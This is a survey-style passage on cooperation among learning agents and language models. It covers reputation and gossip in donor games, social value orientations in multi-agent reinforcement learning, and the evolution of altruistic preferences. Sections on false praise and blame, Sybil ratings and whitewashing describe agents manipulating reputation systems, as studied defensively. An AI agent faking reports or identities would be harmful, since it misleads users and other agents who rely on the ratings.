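The other remedy was to reward each agent partly for the payoff its policy would earn against itself, which is the *homo moralis* utility in a different setting. This raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent, because the agents still disagreed about the labels. When both remedies were used, a population with 5 per cent fixed agents cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time. When the agents also had to learn how to judge one another, cooperation reached 80 per cent only if half of the population were fixed agents. These learners usually settled on image scoring.

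More recent work tries to avoid using fixed agents. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents pass their assessments to neighbours in a social network, so that norms and cooperation can develop together. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation instead changes how much weight a learner gives to different sources of information, which promotes cooperation without rewarding cooperative acts.

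### Language models as judges

Language models do not have to learn what "good" means by trial and error, but they may disagree about whom to call good. Pires and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They differed over bad recipients: most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged refusal, which put these models between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. For nearly all the models, judgments also shifted with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, and even more with the context.

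Small departures from a norm can greatly reduce cooperation. GPT-4o judged donors by a norm close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of those who refused to help good recipients, and simulated populations that used its judgements cooperated little. When Pires and colleagues told models to judge in whatever way would maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved towards image scoring, which did worse than simple standing in their simulations when reputations were public. No language model played the donor game in this study, so the results show how the models' judgements would affect a population that adopted them, not how the models themselves would behave.

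### Language models as players

Vallinder and Hughes had language models play the game. Twelve copies of one model each began with 10 units, and recipients got twice what donors gave up. No pair met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

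Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in all five with GPT-4o, and changed little overall with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Every model faced the same incentives, so the populations differed in which equilibrium they approached. The starting point seems to have mattered. First-generation donations averaged 50 to 54 per cent of the donor's resources in the Claude runs where cooperation grew and 44 to 47 per cent in the other two, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Cutting the record to a single step weakened Claude's cooperation.

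In another version, donors could also give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini did so in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer, while Claude did so in 0.06 per cent and ended up richer. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Results also differed widely between runs of the same model, so a single run should not be trusted.

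In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents form reputations in words. After each encounter, 20 GPT-4o mini agents described and scored themselves and their partner, decided whether to gossip, and chose whether to keep the partner for future rounds. The table shows how often the agents cooperated at the end of three scenarios. The first scenario used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

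| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own assessments, perhaps partly because it carried few warnings. In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of it was positive. The results are less informative about selfish agents, because some of the 20 agents began with prosocial instructions. Agents could also drop bad partners, which the donor game does not allow.

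Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed both advantages. They told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and matched agents randomly so that no pair met twice. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did, but the recipient then sent everyone a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues prove that such gossip can support cooperation if the game never ends and agents value each round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the one before.

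Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, and the other two did so 8 and 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. When the agents knew that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models kept cooperating. The reasoning models also cooperated less when future rounds counted for less. This suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest, to protect their reputations, rather than out of general kindness.

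Tewolde and colleagues found much weaker effects. On their scale, where full cooperation is 1, agents that saw their partners' past actions scored 0.32, compared with 0.07 in single games and 0.59 with a fixed partner. Adding the records of the partners' earlier partners, which agents need to judge whether a refusal to cooperate was justified, lowered the score to 0.23. The models defected against partners that had just defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but they did not reward good conduct, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

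The form of the record may explain part of the gap. Tewolde and colleagues gave agents a list of actions to interpret, while Zhu and colleagues gave theirs messages with explicit verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant good. The Q-learners had the same difficulty. Several models did worse than with full messages even when they had been told. Other differences between the experiments, such as the games and models used, could also matter.

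### False praise and false blame

False reports can make reputations unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the fabricated ones. Two attackers are a mild test, though. An agent that has met few of the others has little experience to compare with, and liars who outnumber honest witnesses could have more influence on reputations.

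In a Sybil attack, one operator controls many identities and can use them to outnumber other participants, which software makes easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. It also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a reputation system that treats each agent's report as independent will overstate the evidence.

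Such manipulation already affects real ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that lets users rate AI agents. On Ethereum, 81 per cent of the valid agents that offered a service had ratings that the study flagged as Sybil feedback. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. The agents that looked most trustworthy had gained the most from the flagged ratings, so users who relied on the scores to choose an agent would have been misled.

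One defence against manipulated ratings is to count only evidence that is expensive to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by following payments outwards from buyers the user already trusts. Fake agents gain nothing by paying one another unless money also reaches them from those buyers. In simulated attacks on records of 66 million real transactions, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of the affected buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similar buyers. The transactions were worth only 6.1 million dollars, about nine cents each, so an attack could still be cheap in absolute terms. The researchers work for Circle, a digital payments company, and other groups have yet to test the method.

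Weighting ratings by competence also helps. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of five to ten agents that boosted their ranking by using one another's services. A ranking based on use alone favoured these groups most, while one that also considered performance gave them much less weight. This works only where someone can measure performance independently of the raters.

### Newcomers without a record

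An agent with a bad record can also start again under a new identity, which researchers call whitewashing. In the donor game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, if donors help every newcomer, an agent that never helps and always changes its name gets 5 per round, while an honest agent nets 4. Donors can remove this advantage by helping newcomers with a probability *p* of at most 0.8, because the whitewasher then averages 5*p* per round, which is no more than 4. In general, donors have to refuse newcomers at least *c*/*b* of the time.

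This harms honest newcomers. At *p* = 0.8, each loses 1 on average the first time it needs help, the same amount an agent gives up by helping once. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes such losses as an inherent social burden when pseudonyms are easy to obtain. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did the opposite of what this calculation supports. They treated partners with no record better than partners that had just cooperated, which would have rewarded an agent for discarding even a good record.

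Making identities scarce would reduce the need for dues. Online services can require proof that each account belongs to a different person, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this does not work for AI agents, which have no body to check and cost almost nothing to copy. It suggests that operators could vouch for their agents or deposit collateral instead. An agent that cheated would forfeit its deposit and need another to start again under a new name, while an honest newcomer would lose only the use of the money. However, deposits also favour agents whose owners can afford them.

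## Giving agents different social value orientations

Most of the designs so far give every agent the same preferences, which can leave agents stuck when a task needs different roles. In the two-player Escape Room, if both agents are selfish, neither pulls the lever. If both are altruists, nothing determines which of them should pull it. If only one is an altruist, the selfish agent always goes to the door, so the altruist pulls the lever.

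On this view, no single social value orientation (SVO) suits every agent, and designers should mix orientations within a population. Kelley and Thibaut, quoted by McKee and colleagues, made a similar point about people: when one person acts for another's benefit, the second often does better by pursuing their own payoffs than by being equally generous. Mixing may also help agents learn, because a population with varied preferences exposes each agent to more kinds of partner. An agent that trains only with agents like itself may do badly with a partner that behaves differently.

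### A target angle or a weighted sum

Designers can build an orientation into a learning agent in two ways. McKee and colleagues treated it as a target. At each step, the agent compares the average reward of the others with its own, and the ratio gives an observed angle. Equal rewards give 45 degrees, and an agent that gets nothing while others gain is at 90 degrees. The agent's utility is

own reward − *w* × |preferred angle − observed angle|

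where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. As in the work on inequity aversion, the rewards are smoothed over time.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum, which they call vector projection. If the preferred angle is θ, the utility is

cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward

This is closer to Griesinger and Livingston's original model. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same weights to costs instead of rewards.

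The two versions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent with a preferred angle of 45 degrees and its partner each get 4, and the agent could raise its partner's reward to 8 without reducing its own. Doing so would raise the observed angle from 45 to 63 degrees, so an agent with a target would refuse, however small *w* is. It would also raise the weighted sum from 5.7 to 8.5, so an agent that maximised the sum would accept. Whether an agent meets its target depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so one with a target of 90 degrees and no reward of its own meets it whether the others average 1 or 100.

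The same angle also means different things in groups of different sizes, because both versions use the others' average. In a group of five, a weighted sum at 45 degrees gives each of the four others only a quarter of the weight the agent gives itself. Weighting all five equally requires an angle of about 76 degrees, whose tangent is 4. The learning method can also change the effective angle. One method used by Mohamed and colleagues adds the weighted sum to the agent's own score, so an agent with a nominal angle of 45 degrees can behave as if its angle were 22.5. Results for "prosocial" agents from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

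### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested the argument for mixing orientations in two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations and 80 mixed ones, each with 30 agents that trained in groups of five. Four of the uniform populations were set at 0 degrees, four at 45 and four at 90. The angles in each mixed population followed a normal distribution with one of five means, from 15 to 75 degrees, and one of four standard deviations, from 5.6 to 11.3 degrees. The table gives the average collective return after training, with standard deviations in brackets, and the average equality score.

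| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
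| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a few of them got most of the reward. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean orientation of 75 degrees earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared the reward far more equally.

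McKee and colleagues attribute the inequality among altruists to a split into givers and takers, which they compare to the lazy-agent problem. When all the agents want the others to have the reward, some agent still has to receive it. Most agents worked for the others and met their target, while a few collected the apples, against their own preferences. These roles stayed fixed even when the other group members changed between episodes. The researchers regard this as a failure because each agent had learned one role instead of a policy that would suit different groups.

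To capture both efficiency and equality, they also compared the median return, the amount earned by an agent in the middle of the population. It averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 and 4.2 in Cleanup. (The collective returns in the table match these medians only if they are totals for all 30 agents, not for groups of five.)

The mixed populations also had different mean angles, which weakens these results as evidence that diversity helps. There was no uniform population at 75 degrees, so the advantage in Cleanup may come from a less extreme angle. An equal split is 30 degrees from a target of 75 degrees and 45 degrees from a target of 90, so agents at 75 degrees have less reason to avoid taking apples than agents at 90. The comparison of medians has the same problem, because a third of the uniform populations were complete altruists and no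 mixed population had so high a mean.

Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45 degrees. Mixed populations earned somewhat more there in HarvestPatch, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation among them, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Within mixed populations, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the mean angle was high, but had no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The mixtures were also narrow. Even with the widest spread, nearly all the agents in a population with a mean of 75 degrees would be above 50, so these populations combined different degrees of altruism and had almost no selfish members.

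The angles affected behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean angle of 75 degrees, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevented crowding. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and more often went to the river while there were still apples to pick. Overall, though, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their target angles implied.

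Agents also split into givers and takers when researchers add concern for others by other methods. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues' highest-producing group, whose agents valued the others' average reward, earned a total of 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. The same researchers' improved inequity-averse agents avoided this split with identical preferences, so diversity is not the only remedy.

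### Different preferences, different behaviour

Agents with different preferences do not necessarily behave differently, because a game may have one best course of action for all of them. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested this in grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents collect green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on the proportions of each color they hold. The researchers used the weighted sum to train four agents with social value orientations of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, and compared them with four selfish agents.

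The selfish agents all collected similar proportions of red and green. The agents with different angles varied widely, and those with higher angles generally cooperated more. A five-player game with several kinds of mushroom gave similar results. Agents with high angles tended to eat mushrooms that rewarded others. Agents with low or negative angles ate the selfish kind, and some also ate a kind that lowered their own reward and destroyed mushrooms that others could have eaten.

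Madhushani and colleagues then trained a new, selfish learner against each set of agents and tested it with unfamiliar partners, such as agents that copied its last move. Each test was scored from 0, the worst result among the agents compared, to 1, the best, and the table gives the learners' average scores. The last column is for selfish agents that had trained only with one another.

| Game | Trained against mixed angles | Trained against selfish agents | Selfish agents |
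|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training against agents with mixed angles gave the best score only in the Stag Hunt, and only by a small margin, but it taught the learner to adapt in two of the games. In the Stag Hunt, the learner tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and in Chicken it did the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against everyone.

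The thresholds for altruists explain that failure. With the game's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist cooperates with anyone if its weight on the other player's payoff is above 2/3. Angles of 60 and 75 degrees correspond to weights of 1.7 and 3.7, so those two agents should always cooperate, and the other two should always defect. The trained agents did learn these unconditional strategies. None of them punished defection, so the learner had no reason to cooperate. Agents can therefore train in a population with very different preferences without learning reciprocity.

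### Learning who does what

A designer may not know in advance which orientations a task needs. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the agents learn them. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to every other agent and what share to keep. As in the earlier work on learned incentives, it adjusts these shares to increase the reward it gets from the game once the recipients have responded. The shares an agent receives define its role, and its policy depends on that role. The designer sets the number of distinct sharing patterns, and therefore the number of roles. Training also encourages agents to keep their roles over time.

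In a three-agent Escape Room game where two agents have to pull the lever, agents trained with the new method settled into stable roles, one at the door and two at the lever. Agents trained with the earlier method of learned incentives needed about four times as much experience to reach a solution, and they kept switching roles. In Cleanup with ten agents, those trained with the new method earned about twice as much reward as those trained with the earlier one.

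In the ten-player game, the method worked with two, three or four roles but did much worse with one or nine. With one role, the agents all became alike, and with nine, some behaved almost at random. So the designer still has to know something about how the work should be divided.

Li and colleagues welcome the fixed division of labour that McKee and colleagues saw as a failure, partly because the two studies used different settings. Li and colleagues kept the same agents together, so each could rely on the others to do their jobs. McKee and colleagues drew a new group of five each time, so a group of specialists might have nobody to do a necessary job.

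Fixed roles can also be unfair. In two-player Cleanup, the agent that picked apples kept passing reward to the cleaner. In the three-player Escape Room, however, the agents at the lever passed reward during training to the agent at the door, which was already gaining the most. Almost all sharing stopped once the roles were settled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a static division of roles may leave some agents worse off.

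Taking turns would be fairer but is harder to learn. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in the Escape Room a running record of everyone's results in earlier episodes, and made each agent's gains count for less when it had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever-pulling, but they earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because they had no signal for whose turn it was.

### How people judge the agents

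People who can choose which agents to work with may avoid the selfish ones in a mixed population. McKee, Bai and Fiske studied how orientation affects this choice in Coins, a game where two players of different colours pick up coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

They trained agents with orientations of 0 and 45 degrees. To vary skill separately from orientation, they made one version of each agent move at random half of the time. In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four versions, rated their warmth (how well-intentioned an agent seems) and competence (how well it achieves its aims), and said which they preferred.

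Orientation had a large effect on perceived warmth. In the first study, the 45-degree agents averaged 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the selfish agents averaged 0.75. People preferred the 45-degree agents, and their impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than the points they had earned with each agent did. After controlling for warmth, people liked agents less the more competent the agents seemed. They even preferred the selfish agent that often moved at random to the selfish agent that did not.

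In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People who rated their agent as warmer were more likely to stay with it, while rated competence made no significant difference. Some participants in the first study said they were angry at the selfish agents, and others felt guilty about taking coins from the 45-degree agents.

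The studies covered only two orientations in short games with American participants, and each participant played with one agent at a time. They do not show how people would judge a group where one agent's selfishness helped the others coordinate. But they suggest that a mix of orientations that works well among agents could be unpopular with the people who have to deal with the selfish ones.

Researchers can also assign a social value orientation (SVO) to language models. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives each model player an SVO angle and a description of what the angle means.

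### Random preferences during training

A designer can change every agent's orientation from one episode to the next instead of keeping it fixed. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argues that agents trained to always cooperate would be unprepared for partners that defect. He wanted agents to learn when to cooperate as well as how.

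At the start of each training episode, Baker's method divides the agents into random teams and sets how much of their reward teammates share, so the weight an agent gives to its teammates' rewards can range from very little to a lot. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and some get better information than others. An agent that is unsure whether another is on its side has to judge by how the other behaves. After training, Baker tested the agents with no reward sharing and no uncertainty, so each played only for its own reward.

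In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, ordinary selfish learners learned to always defect. Each episode had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, well above the 50 per cent needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, so selfish agents could have cooperated, but these did not learn to. The agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with one another. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were not unconditional altruists.

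Uncertainty was essential to this result. Reciprocity appeared sooner when there was more uncertainty, and it never appeared when teammates shared their reward equally and knew who was on their team. Those agents could decide how to treat a partner without watching what it did. It also mattered that agents knew different things and practiced against earlier versions of themselves.

Baker also tested whether the agents would respond to behavior they had only observed. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. When the watching agent then played, it was much more likely to defect on a partner that had always defected than on one that had always cooperated. The agents were less reliable at tracking several partners. After an agent played a few rounds with another trained agent and then watched that agent play a defector, it cooperated more with its earlier partner than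 with the defector, but it still made many mistakes. Training more against past versions of themselves made the agents considerably better at this.

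## Whether agents that care about others are exploited

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an altruist that cooperates with everyone earns 0 against a selfish partner, which earns 5. This difference matters more when payoffs determine which designs survive, for instance because users copy the agents that earn the most.

Suppose a share *p* of a large population are altruists of this kind, the rest are selfish, and agents meet at random. An altruist then earns 3*p* on average, and a selfish agent earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The selfish agent therefore earns 1 + *p* more than the altruist for any *p*.

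| Share of altruists | Altruist's payoff | Selfish agent's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

As the design with the higher payoff spreads, the altruists disappear and the average payoff falls towards 1. The selfish agents end up with lower payoffs than they had among altruists, but none can gain by changing. Agents that care about others survive only if their partners respond to them differently or they meet different partners.

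### Preferences that others can see

Economists study this problem with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Each agent acts to maximise its utility, which may include concern for others, but only its own payoff determines how fast its type spreads. Economists use this model to find which utility functions survive.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, illustrate the approach with a game in which two agents each choose an effort, and each one's effort helps the other. In a numerical version, an agent with effort *e* whose partner's effort is *f* gets

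*e*(*f*/2 + 12 − *e*)

An agent that adds *a* times its partner's payoff to its own does best with an effort of 6 + (1 + *a*)*f*/4. If both agents know each other's *a* and play the resulting equilibrium, they earn the following payoffs.

| Agent's weight | Partner's weight | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
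| 1 | 0 | 61.7 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 72 | 72 |

The only stable altruism weight in this game is 1/3. A single altruist with that weight earns 64.3 in a selfish population, slightly more than the 64 that selfish agents earn from one another, so its type spreads. A selfish agent that enters a population of these altruists earns 66.9, less than the altruists' 67.5, and fails to spread. Agents with a weight of 1 earn the most together, but a selfish newcomer earns even more among them.

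The moderate altruist gains because its partner can see that it will work harder, which makes extra effort worthwhile for the partner too. The selfish partner still earns more than the altruist, but the altruist earns more than it would by being selfish. Comparing the two agents' payoffs is therefore a poor way to judge whether caring about others is a mistake.

Visibility can also favour spite. If each agent's effort harms the other, so that −*f* replaces *f*/2 in the formula, the stable weight is −1/3. Two agents with this weight earn 13.5 each, while two selfish agents would earn 16.

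In the Prisoner's Dilemma, visible altruism does not help, because a selfish partner defects whatever the altruist does. Agents can benefit from being visibly willing to cooperate conditionally. Those with enough guilt can cooperate with one another, getting 3 each, and defect on partners they can see are selfish, getting 1 each. A selfish agent then gets only 1 from every partner. This does not protect the guilty learners in Cleanup, which respond to gaps in reward and cannot see what their partners want.

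Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result in 2007. As DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it, if agents can have any utility function and can see one another's, a population is unstable whenever it gets less than the best joint outcome. Newcomers can invade by acting like the residents when they meet residents and cooperating when they meet one another, which economists call the secret handshake.

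These results assume that agents always respond rationally to the preferences they see. DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow agents that commit to one action, and find that altruism is then no longer the only stable strategy. In the effort game, an agent that always chooses an effort of 9 earns 67.5 among altruists with a weight of 1/3, the same as they do, so selection does not remove it. But a selfish agent that meets this inflexible agent earns 68.1, while an altruist earns 67.5. If enough inflexible agents accumulate, selfish agents again earn more than altruists.

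The effort that reasoning takes can change the result again. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that a fixed action wins if agents play only one game, because it takes little effort to learn and carry out. An agent that plays many different games would need a separate action for each. When learning and carrying out these actions takes enough effort, a single utility function that includes others' payoffs becomes stable in their simulations.

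### Preferences that others cannot see

A partner cannot respond to altruism it cannot observe, so a hidden altruist gives up payoff and gets nothing in return. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that when preferences are hidden, self-interest is stable against small invasions in essentially any standard environment. The result requires the population to split into many groups when it interacts. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that self-interest prevails when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random.

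Many real cases lie in between, because agents sometimes learn something about their partners. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if agents rarely receive it. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors and cooperate only when each has proof that the other is a newcomer. They earn 3 instead of 1 on those occasions and otherwise do as well as everyone else.

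A vague signal does not have this effect, however often agents receive it. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable. In a strict equilibrium, such as mutual defection here, any agent that deviates alone gets a lower payoff. While cooperators are rare, most partners that seem slightly cooperative are selfish, so trusting them lowers an agent's payoff on average.

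This suggests that occasional proof of an agent's preferences is more useful to designers than constant hints. An agent's description of its motives is weak evidence, since a selfish agent also has a reason to claim that it cares about others. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to deceive, but assume that agents that interact repeatedly can learn each other's preferences.

### Guessing at a partner's altruism

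An agent that cannot see its partner's preferences has to guess the probability *q* that its partner will cooperate. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the agent's expected payoff by 1 + *q* and raises its partner's by 4 − *q*. The agent therefore cooperates when its weight on the partner's payoff is at least (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*). In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where fear is larger than greed, this threshold is (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*).

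| Expected chance that the partner cooperates | Weight needed, greed larger | Weight needed, fear larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A selfish agent has a weight of 0, so it defects in both games whatever it believes. These thresholds agree with the formula that Hashidate derives for agents with private preferences. However, according to an earlier proposition in his preprint, selfish players cooperate when fear exceeds greed. That cannot be right, because a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever its partner does.

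Hashidate argues that cooperation depends less on how altruistic agents are than on what they believe about each other's altruism and how much they trust those beliefs. He models an agent that doubts its estimate and therefore considers it more likely that its partner is less altruistic. In his example, the agent initially believes there is a 64 per cent chance that its partner's altruism is above a benchmark. Increasing doubt lowers this to 57, then 36, then 1 per cent. He concludes that cooperation breaks down once this probability falls below half.

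Hashidate's conclusion fits games where fear is larger than greed, because there an agent needs less altruism to cooperate when it expects its partner to cooperate. But his numerical example has payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, where greed is larger. In this example, an agent sure that its partner will cooperate needs an altruism weight of 1 to cooperate, while an agent sure that its partner will defect needs only 1/9. Doubt about the partner should therefore make the agent more willing to cooperate. Hashidate gets the opposite result because he relies on what he calls an approximation, which ignores how the partner would respond.

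The difference affects how a selfish agent can exploit an altruist. In the greed-dominated game, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 cooperates with a partner it expects to defect, so a selfish partner gets 5 by admitting that it is selfish. If the partner pretended to be cooperative, the altruist would defect and both would get 1. In the fear-dominated game, the same altruist defects on a partner it knows to be selfish, so the partner has to appear trustworthy to exploit it.

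Hashidate proposes testing his theory with people. He predicts that among people with the same social value orientation, those more confident in their beliefs about a partner's generosity should cooperate more. By the thresholds above, this should happen when fear is larger than greed and people expect cooperation, but the opposite may happen when greed is larger.

### Like meeting like

Hidden concern for others can survive if agents that have it meet one another more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this with an index of assortativity, σ. When a new type of agent is very rare, σ is the probability that an agent of that type meets another of the same type. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 for encounters between siblings.

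Alger and Weibull show that *homo moralis* is evolutionarily stable when *k*, the weight it gives to the payoff it would get if its partner did the same, equals σ. A rare newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ, so its expected payoff equals the utility of *homo moralis* with *k* = σ. The residents already choose the action that maximises this utility, so no newcomer that acts differently can do better. The theorem requires the best action to be unique. They also show that a population that behaves differently from this *homo moralis* can be invaded if it has only one stable way of behaving and newcomers can be of any type.

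Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with agents free to randomise, their formula gives these results:

| Assortativity σ | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0% | 1 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 2/3 or more | 100% | 3 |

When *homo moralis* can choose only between always cooperating and always defecting, a weight of 1/2 is enough for full cooperation. Allowing randomisation raises the required weight because an agent that defects only occasionally is harder to keep out of a population of cooperators. Such an agent gains 2 each time it defects on a cooperator. When it meets its own kind, it gains 2 from each of its own defections but loses 3 from each of its partner's, a net loss of 1. It therefore earns more than the cooperators until σ reaches 2/3.

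The limits of 1/4 and 2/3 are also the thresholds for an ordinary altruist. Two altruists with weight σ who play the equilibrium in which they randomise would cooperate exactly as often as the agents in the table. So in this game, the behaviour that survives does not show whether the agents are Kantian or altruistic.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to fix it. According to the paper, the result also fails if agents can settle on equilibria that are mixed or in which they play different roles. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The case that assortment protects agents that care about others is therefore stronger than the case for any particular utility function.

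An operator that runs many copies of one program and has them work mostly with each other creates high assortativity for that design. A public marketplace that pairs agents at random creates very little. Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, so their analysis leaves out agents that choose their own partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it includes how preferences affect who meets whom.

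### Choosing partners

Suppose half of a population always cooperates and half always defects. If cooperators spend a share *r* of their encounters with one another, they earn 3*r* and defectors earn 5 − 4*r*. If agents meet at random, *r* is 1/2 and defectors earn twice as much as cooperators. Cooperators earn more once *r* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Agents that can leave a defector or choose their next partner help to raise *r*, even if they cannot see anyone's preferences.

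Learning agents can discover this protection themselves. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish Q-learners that chose their partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against defectors. Learners that met at random learned to always defect. In other experiments, agents also learned when to leave a partner. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes agents that avoided exploitation by using "out-for-tat", or walking away from defectors. It adds a mathematical account in which such rules work by changing which partners an agent can expect to meet, and therefore the reward it learns from.

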